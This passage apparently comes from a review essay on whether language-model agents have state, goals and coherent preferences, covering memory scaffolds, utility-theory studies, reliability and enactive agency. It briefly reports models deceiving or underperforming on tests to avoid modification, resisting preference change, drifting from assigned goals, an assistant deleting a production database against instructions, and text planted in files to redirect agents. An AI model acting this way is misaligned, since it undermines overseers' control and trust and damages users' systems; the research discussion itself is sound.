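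ARC Prize does not average its scores over repeated runs, so small differences within a column mean little, but the differences between the columns are much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

It is harder to say which part of the scaffold caused the improvements. OpenAI and ARC Prize both changed two settings at once, the retention of hidden reasoning and the treatment of long histories, and neither published a separate score for each. At the "none" setting, in the bottom row of the table, Astra's score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent with the provider scaffold. If "none" turns hidden reasoning off completely, the scaffold had no hidden reasoning to keep, so this improvement must have come from something else, most obviously a fuller record of the visible history.

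The models' training may also have contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and with summaries of long conversations, so the official scaffold not only deprived them of information but also put them in less familiar conditions.

Neither test compared an agent with memory to one without, because even the standard scaffold let Astra choose notes to carry forward. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player faced. ARC Prize still uses the standard scaffold partly because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

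The results are still strong evidence that these agents have state that affects how they act, because changing what the scaffold carried forward greatly changed how well the same model played. They also support Perrier and Bennett's observation that an agent's continuity depends on how someone has arranged its record.

The form of the record can matter as much as its length. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the history of play and uses it to plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games. The researchers reran any game on which Sol had scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and kept the higher score. The result is a less direct test of memory because the scaffold also organised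 the model's experiments and planning.

### Learning after deployment

Agents can learn a good deal after release without changing their weights. Astra learned the controls and goals of unfamiliar games this way. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold that goes further by letting a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt while it plays. In CoALA's scheme, the skills and the prompt are procedural memory, so even this kind of memory can change while the weights stay fixed.

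*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through the prompt with learning through the weights. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 109 tasks in four environments: repairing one software library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to a financial database. The agent attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from experience of earlier tasks.

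The agent succeeded in 28.8 percent of attempts on average when it had no record of earlier tasks. Putting transcripts of earlier attempts into the prompt raised the average to as much as 49.4 percent. Adding reinforcement learning, which adjusted a small set of extra weights to shift probability from less successful attempts at a task to more successful ones, raised it to 51.6 percent.

The transcripts produced most of the gain, but they also led the agent to often skip inspecting the current task or checking its work. Because it already had information about its environment, it looked up less and finished sooner. Reinforcement learning restored some of the inspection and checking without restoring the extra lookups. It added a modest 2.2 points in one small model, but raised the average under all four rules the researchers tried for choosing transcripts. A different training method, in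 which the model learned from a copy of itself that had been given a successful attempt or feedback, had mixed effects.

Other researchers update the weights while the model is in use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers in this fast-growing area. Some methods train the model briefly on a single query before it answers. Others add a periodic "sleep" phase that transfers experience from the context into the weights. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update a subset of the weights during use, with a training objective designed to improve the prediction of the next token. If an agent uses such a method, its weights become part of its changing state:

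$$(s_t, \theta_t, o_t) \longrightarrow (a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

Perrier and Bennett object that memory never updates the model itself. That objection would not apply to this agent, and they acknowledge that future models might have state built in.

Developers can also update a model between periods of use. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained models on text newer than their original training data. Most of the benefit came in the first third of training, which suggests that short, regular updates could keep a model current. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that the best method depends on what has changed. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for adapting to new facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. An external scaffold was enough for some other changes.

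Updating a model's weights is costly and risks damaging its other skills, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is the loss of certification. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so an update can make them out of date. An agent that learns only through its record keeps the certified weights, but its behaviour can still change considerably, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. Tests of the weights alone may therefore be of little use in predicting what the agent will do after months of use.

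## Whether a language-model agent has goals and consistent preferences

The coding agent that repaired a failing test carried the programmer's request from one call to the next, and every command it ran served that request. Classical decision theory goes beyond purposeful behaviour on a single task and requires an agent's choices to be consistent enough for one set of preferences to explain them all.

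### From preferences to a utility function

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference. When there are finitely many outcomes, we can summarise complete and transitive preferences by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 5 and 1.

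Most decisions also involve risk. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, considered preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. They added two conditions. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that replacing one prize in a lottery with a better one, and changing nothing else, makes the lottery better. Their theorem states that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility,

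$$U(L) = p_1 U(o_1) + p_2 U(o_2) + \dots$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of outcome $o_1$, and so on. If A, B and C have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, an even chance of A or C is worth 5, so the agent would rather have B for certain.

The theorem gives no reason why an agent should meet its conditions. Money pumps are meant to supply one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to exchange any outcome for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer, and a trader who repeats the round 1,000 times collects $30.

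According to the book *Money-Pump Arguments*, such an example is meant to prove that an otherwise rational agent that breaks the rule would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) raises the practical worry that if a language model manages someone's money and its choices form a cycle, the other party to a deal could drain that person's wealth.

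### The objection that nothing forces an agent to maximise utility

AI safety researchers have often inferred that sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise it would pursue strategies that are worse than others available to it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem implies that agents must act this way to avoid such strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that agents who meet their conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. The conclusion that other agents will pursue worse strategies depends on further assumptions about how they choose over a series of trades, and those assumptions may be false.

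*There are no coherence theorems* focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a job in Paris with a bonus to the same job without one, but cannot rank a job in Rome against either. It might swap the Paris job with the bonus for the Rome job, then swap the Rome job for the Paris job without the bonus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up worse off. It can avoid this loss by never accepting an outcome worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap, and its preferences would remain incomplete.

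Critics answer that an agent following this rule looks, from the outside, as if it had complete preferences. Once it has given up Paris with the bonus to get Rome, it acts as if it considers Rome at least as good. This reply supports a weaker claim than the original, because the utility function describes the agent's choices after the fact. The function might have been different if the offers had arrived in another order, so it is of limited use for predicting what the agent will do. A language-model agent also can't follow the rule unless its scaffold keeps a record of the outcomes the agent has given up.

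It is easy to fit a utility function to behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts purely at random. The informative test is whether utilities fitted to some of an agent's choices predict its other choices.

### Three things that people call a goal

Evidence for one of the following three claims about the coding agent is often weak evidence for the others. The first is that its prompt gives it a goal, to make the test pass, and a different prompt would give it a different one. The second is that training may have left it with dispositions that appear whatever the prompt says, such as a tendency to choose short tasks over long ones. The third is that it might keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change, for example by still looking for ways to edit the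 file after the programmer told it to leave the code alone.

### Preferences left by training

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, because models sometimes favour an option for its position. The researchers then treated each outcome's utility as varying randomly around an average, which gives

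$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average utility, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1, and the language model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were a coin toss. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade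 about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this last result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer and on a five-point scale with one. GPT-4o's answers on the four-point scale again ranked the countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

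The two results are compatible. GPT-4o showed a steady pattern when forced to pick, so it has some leaning. But that leaning disappears when the model can decline to choose, which makes it a poor guide to what the model will do in practice, because most real decisions allow more than two answers.

Utilities can also fit one list of outcomes and fail on slight variations of it. If a model prefers a partly restored forest to a new museum, it should also prefer a fully restored forest to the museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Each outcome had seven versions, from least to most desirable, and models compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

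| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 setups was 59.5 percent, far below the nearly 100 percent that Ajayi and colleagues expected of a coherent chooser. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, so consistency did not always increase with model size. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but not GLM-4.5.

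This test is strict because a model fails if it chooses the better version even one time fewer out of 20 than the worse one. Most models' choices did move in the right direction overall. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model whose choices never change passes. Claude Opus 4.6 responded little to the improvements on average, which may have helped its score. The clearest sign of inconsistency is that models picked the better version 97.3 percent of the time when they compared the two directly, but did not reliably choose it more often when they compared each version with something else.

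Both studies asked about hypothetical outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of that correlation came from weaker models that favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because choosing by position is incoherent too. That is right if the concern is whether a model can be exploited, but choosing by position is no evidence of which tasks a model prefers.

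The models did have recognisable tastes. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write anything. Developers have no obvious reason to train an assistant to avoid tedious work, so Wang and colleagues think these preferences arose unintentionally. They could not test this because they had no access to the models as they were before their later training. The newest models in their study and in Ajayi and colleagues' study predate GPT-6 Astra.

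A language model can prefer one outcome to another without being motivated to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

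| Change to the prompt | How often the entry with the change won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to make an effort, and harmful outcomes affected their work, but their own rankings made no detectable difference. This counts against treating the rankings as goals that drive behaviour in other situations. It does not make them meaningless, since a conscientious person might also write equally well for any sponsor.

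An agent that acts for someone else also needs a consistent view of that person's preferences. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that $50 would make up for switching to the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks like this on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies across six models. A booking agent relying on these estimates could make poor choices for its user even if its own preferences were consistent.

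### Goals written in the prompt

An agent may understand its task and have the skills for it, but still not put them to full use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the result it would get by using all its relevant ability. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres, full use of the agent's ability would give 18, and it actually reaches 17.4, its goal-directedness is 2.4 / 3, or 0.8. An agent with little ability can still score 1 by doing its best.

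Everitt and colleagues estimated $R_c$ by testing each skill separately. The agent could measure a block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, so a good estimate took several. Models measured each block many times when estimating its height was the whole task, but significantly fewer times when it was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then took only one per block. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but most of the gap remained.

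Everitt and colleagues suggest that training models to finish promptly or keep answers short may compete with the goal in the prompt. They tested models from early 2025 or before and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer agents use their abilities more fully, although the benchmark compares agents with people rather than with the best they can do themselves.

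Agents can also drift from an assigned goal during a task. *Technical Report* (2025), which tested agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, found that every agent drifted more in long tasks where its environment pushed against the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents resist such pressure much better. When told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, they generally did so. But when the context already contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often adopted its behaviour and did not return to the assigned goal. The goal an agent pursues therefore depends on the history in its context as well as on its instructions.

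How an agent fails can also be evidence about its goals. If it makes the same error every time, it may be pursuing something other than its task. If its errors differ from run to run, a hidden goal is a less likely explanation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, ran models on each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

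$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is the spread of the results around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the target is 10. An agent that always produces 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. An agent that produces 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

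Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when the same model answered the same question several times, its longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones, with similar accuracy. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent. The researchers expect that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

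That prediction goes further than the measure can support, because incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a better model reduces squared bias from 4 to 0.1 and variance from 1 to 0.4. Its results are less scattered and its total error falls from 5 to 0.5, but its incoherence rises from 20 to 80 percent. An agent with a steady goal can also make scattered errors, as when a footballer keeps aiming at the same corner and misses on both sides. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they thought training had rewarded the right thing, and they accept that systematic errors could come to dominate where it had not.

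### Why a general agent must contain a model of its environment

An agent that can achieve many different goals seems to need some knowledge of what its actions do. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.
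- The agent always observes the complete state, and its policy involves no chance.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching a workshop and then pressing a button. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. For $n$ greater than 1, the error is at most

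$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth when $n$ is 51 and within about 0.06 when $n$ is 201. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. For example, the agent might face a lever that sometimes releases a coin. An experimenter lets it aim for either at most 60 coins in 100 pulls or more than 60, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The experimenter then repeats the offer with 61, 62 and so on. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when the number reaches 70, its policy implies that the lever releases a coin about 70 percent of the time.

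Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, their method worked even with agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

Language-model agents do not meet the theorem's assumptions. They usually observe only part of their environment, their output is partly random, and other people may change the files the agents work on. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the parts it cannot observe. The theorem is still suggestive. Because it concerns the policy of the whole system, the model of the environment could be partly in the agent's notes. GPT-6 Astra's notes on what each control did in a game are a plain-text model of this kind.

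The theorem assumes that an agent is competent, but not that its preferences meet the consistency conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Richens and colleagues say current agents do not satisfy. It also takes the goals as given, so an agent that could achieve any goal someone wrote in its prompt would contain a model of its environment even if it had no lasting goal of its own.

### Goals that outlast an instruction

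The experiments support the claims that agents pursue the goals in their prompts, though imperfectly, and that training disposes them to choose some things over others. There is much less evidence that they keep a goal after their instructions change. Success at an assigned task cannot provide that evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with a different objective may still appear competent and helpful, because being helpful serves that objective.

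Mazeika and colleagues looked for a related attitude by asking models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended more strongly to disfavour reversals of their strongest preferences. However, the models were only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say that these choices do not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites more direct evidence from other experiments, in which models behaved deceptively or underperformed on tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

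Dispositions from training can work against an instruction. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even though the prompt asked for the best entry. That shows a lasting aversion to harm, but not a goal that the agent makes plans to achieve. Inconsistent choices may also come from more than one set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model has several preference rankings and that different answers reflect different rankings. This raises the question of whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing.

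An agent can continue its old behaviour by repeating patterns in its context, which is a simpler explanation than a persisting goal. The 2025 study of goal drift found signs that agents become more prone to this as their context fills up. An agent that keeps editing code after the programmer has told it to stop might be pursuing its old goal, or it might be continuing a transcript that consists mostly of edits. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by deleting the transcript, keeping the new instruction, and checking whether the edits resume.

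## Acting through text, sampling and sensitivity to wording

An agent that continues an old task after a new instruction may only be repeating patterns in its context. It may also behave differently on the next run, because software samples its output at random. Perrier and Bennett treat sampling, sensitivity to wording and reliance on text as three ways language-model agents differ from normal agents.

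### Random policies in classical theory

Suppose the coding agent from the first section has just seen a test fail. It can open either the program file or the test file, and it opens the program file 60 percent of the time. If that choice leads to a successful repair with a probability of 0.9, and the other choice with a probability of 0.8, the agent's overall chance of success is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.86$$

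Always opening the program file would be slightly better, at 0.9. But both rules are policies, since a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is by definition a set of probabilities for actions.

Acting at random can even be the best choice. Suppose a footballer shoots a penalty to the left or right and scores unless the goalkeeper dives to the same side. If the footballer shoots left with probability $p$ and the goalkeeper knows $p$, the goalkeeper will dive towards the likelier side, so the chance of scoring is $1 - \max(p, 1-p)$. Always shooting left gives 0, shooting left 70 percent of the time gives 0.3, and shooting left half the time gives the maximum, 0.5. In game theory, a perfectly rational player facing such an opponent therefore acts at random.

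Perrier and Bennett object more specifically that theories of agency usually assume consistent behaviour under identical conditions, which is hard to guarantee with sampling. But a random policy should count as consistent if its probabilities stay the same. Fixed weights and a fixed prompt give the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. The agent's policy is therefore stable even when its actions vary, although an observer needs many runs to see this.

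The variation still matters to anyone who relies on the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it with

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds in nine runs out of ten, and 0 if it succeeds in half. Two agents can both have an average success rate of 50 percent but very different consistency. One might always solve the same half of the tasks and score 1, while the other has an even chance on every task and scores 0. A user can plan around the first agent's failures but not the second's.

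*ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a measure that credits an agent only if it succeeds in all of $k$ runs. If each run independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the agent succeeds in all of eight runs only 43 percent of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. The models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

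### How errors compound over a long task

Even a small failure rate becomes serious when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) warn that an agent that designs and follows a cake recipe with 98 percent accuracy could still end up putting eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent working alone may base its next step on its own mistake.

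Errors would still compound if a language model always picked its most probable token instead of sampling. A program with no randomness would also have a 37 percent chance of success if 1 percent of the situations it met exposed a bug.

Correction makes a much bigger difference. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any damage, only 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success becomes

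$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.1)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

The coding agent could make such corrections because it reran the test after editing the file. If the edit had been wrong, the next prompt would have contained another error report.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives evidence of this from robot control. The researchers let GPT-6 Astra take up to ten times the usual number of steps, without resetting the scene after a mistake. On RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, its success rate roughly tripled to 81.9 percent. On Bench2Dex, which requires dexterous robot hands, it more than doubled. Some attempts may have needed only more time, but the researchers also saw the model detect failed actions and change its approach, for example by trying a different grasp after an object slipped.

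Newer models also seem to learn more from their mistakes between attempts. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models balance a pendulum and keep a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Most of the models did about equally well on their first attempts, but newer ones improved much more on later attempts. The main exception was Claude Mythos Preview, which often balanced the pendulum better from the start.

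An agent can correct an error only if it detects the error and can still undo the damage. GPT-6 Astra often struggled to tell whether it had physically completed a task and could not reliably recover from irreversible failures. On real robots, safety and mechanical limits also made repeated attempts harder. Software agents can do irreversible damage too. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The 37 percent figure is therefore a reasonable warning about long tasks with irreversible steps, but too pessimistic for work that an agent can test and undo.

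### Paraphrase and irrelevant text

Perrier and Bennett's second objection is that small changes in wording can greatly change what a model does. In classical decision theory, an agent has preferences between outcomes, so its choice should not depend on how those outcomes are described.

People often fail to meet this standard. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a guaranteed result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Seventy-two percent chose the guaranteed option when told it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when told that 400 people would die. People are agents despite such framing effects, so sensitivity to wording does not disqualify language-model agents either, although it can make them less rational and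 dependable.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this sensitivity by giving an agent the same tasks in different words, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The score is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy with the original wording}},\; 1\right)$$

An agent that solves 80 tasks in the original wording and 72 when they are paraphrased scores 0.9. The formula can miss changes that cancel out. If the agent fails ten tasks it previously solved and solves ten it previously failed, it still scores 1. Sampling can also change the results between two runs with identical wording, so a fair test should compare the effect of paraphrasing with the effect of running the agent again.

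Rabanser and colleagues also change details such as date formats and the order of data fields. *ReliabilityBench* adds irrelevant context and users who correct themselves halfway through a request. It treats robustness to such changes as separate from consistency, because an agent may give steady results with one wording and still fail with another.

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents most urgently needed improvement in consistency and in predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Robustness was not among the most urgent needs, which suggests that wording was not the main cause of those agents' unreliability.

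Some responses to a change of wording are reasonable. Models behaved differently when Khan and colleagues added a "No preference" option and when Zhou and Ackerman replaced "skilled" with "world-class". Neither change was a pure paraphrase, because the first allowed an answer that models could not give before and the second set a higher standard.

Irrelevant text can also affect models' answers. Ding and colleagues found that a coding history changed the style of models' answers to unrelated questions.

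Language-model agents have an additional weakness because their instructions and observations arrive in the same form. A chess program cannot mistake its opponent's move for a change to the rules. A coding agent, however, might open a file containing a sentence that reads like a new instruction, and the model has to work out from context whether to follow it. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that redirects the agent.

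### The enactive definition of agency

The third charge is that language models deal with the world only through tokens. Perrier and Bennett regard this as a form of computational dualism and warn that a model given a description of an object may miss information it would get by sensing the object. But receiving encoded information does not set language models apart from classical agents, because every agent receives limited information in some form. The thermostat gets a single temperature reading, and the chess program gets symbols that stand for pieces.

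A deeper version of the objection comes from the enactive approach to cognitive science, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them together.
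- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity:** the system acts according to goals or norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

They argue for individuality on the grounds that an observer cannot be what makes something an agent, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on.

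They considered defining asymmetry by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of cause also fail, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. They settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

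In the first two equations, the system's state $S$ and the environment's state $E$ affect each other under a set of conditions $Q$. In the third, the system changes $p$, which is part of $Q$, over some period $T$. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces the support of solid ground with free fall.

The following cases show why Barandiaran and colleagues require all three conditions.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norms | Agent? |
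|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium produces its own membrane and the chemical reactions that keep it alive. Sugar is good for it, whatever an observer thinks, because those reactions would stop without food.

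### The case that language models fail the definition

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does not sustain it. It fails the normativity condition because its developers choose what training rewards, and doing a task badly does not threaten its existence. They add that models can often identify an error when asked to look for one, but do not notice it unprompted.

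Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, but a scaffold lets its output shape its later input. For example, when the coding agent edits a file, it changes the result of its next test. They conclude that a language model is a "library-that-talks" and not an autonomous agent. But they accept that a model with the right extensions may already count as an autonomous agent if the term only means a system that efficiently completes a sequence of tasks automatically.

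Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make the narrower claim that language models are not linguistic agents in the way people are. They argue that human language requires a body, participation with other people and something at stake. One of their examples is "algospeak", coded words such as "unalive" for "dead" that people invent to get around automatic moderation. People do this because they urgently want to keep talking about a subject, whereas a chatbot loses nothing if the conversation ends.

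Some of Birhane and McGann's other evidence is about how chatbots behaved at the time, such as losing track of a conversation, and newer models may behave differently. Their argument about stakes does not depend on how well chatbots perform. They allow that engineers might one day build artificial linguistic agents, but say that fluent text would not be evidence of success.

### Whether the definition asks too much

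The enactive definition also excludes most classical artificial agents. People build and maintain thermostats and chess programs, and neither has anything at stake when it performs badly. Barandiaran and colleagues accept a similar result for robots, which they say people usually call agents because the parts move together and the whole does something useful. Language-model agents that fail this definition are therefore in the same class as the systems Perrier and Bennett use as examples of normal agents, so failing it does not make them abnormal by the standards of AI.

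The definition does not rule out artificial agents in principle. Barandiaran and colleagues say that it can apply to things that are not alive. They also say that an agent's norms may begin outside it, as social norms do, if the agent adopts them and is affected by its own success or failure. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the definition's three conditions do not mention life, and considers whether groups and combinations of people and machines could meet them.

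Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency emerges from social interactions rather than belonging to an individual system, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also warn that describing models as agents can shift blame away from the companies that develop them. This is a good reason to assign responsibility carefully, but it does not settle whether a particular system pursues goals or responds to feedback.

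### Language models that control robots

Current models accept images as well as text, and their output can move machines. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that images only turn the library into a "media-library", because the model still does not explore its surroundings and learn from what it observes as it moves. The 2026 robot studies contradict part of this. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra moved the camera to get the views it needed for its next actions. It also recognised many failed actions from new observations, without a person pointing them out. Its goals still came from people, so these results do not show that it has norms of its own.

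Progress was rapid during 2026. In July, Berman and colleagues reported that models completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks when they directly controlled a simulated robot arm. No model could make a simulated humanoid stand up from a collapsed position. Models did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller that handled the detailed movements.

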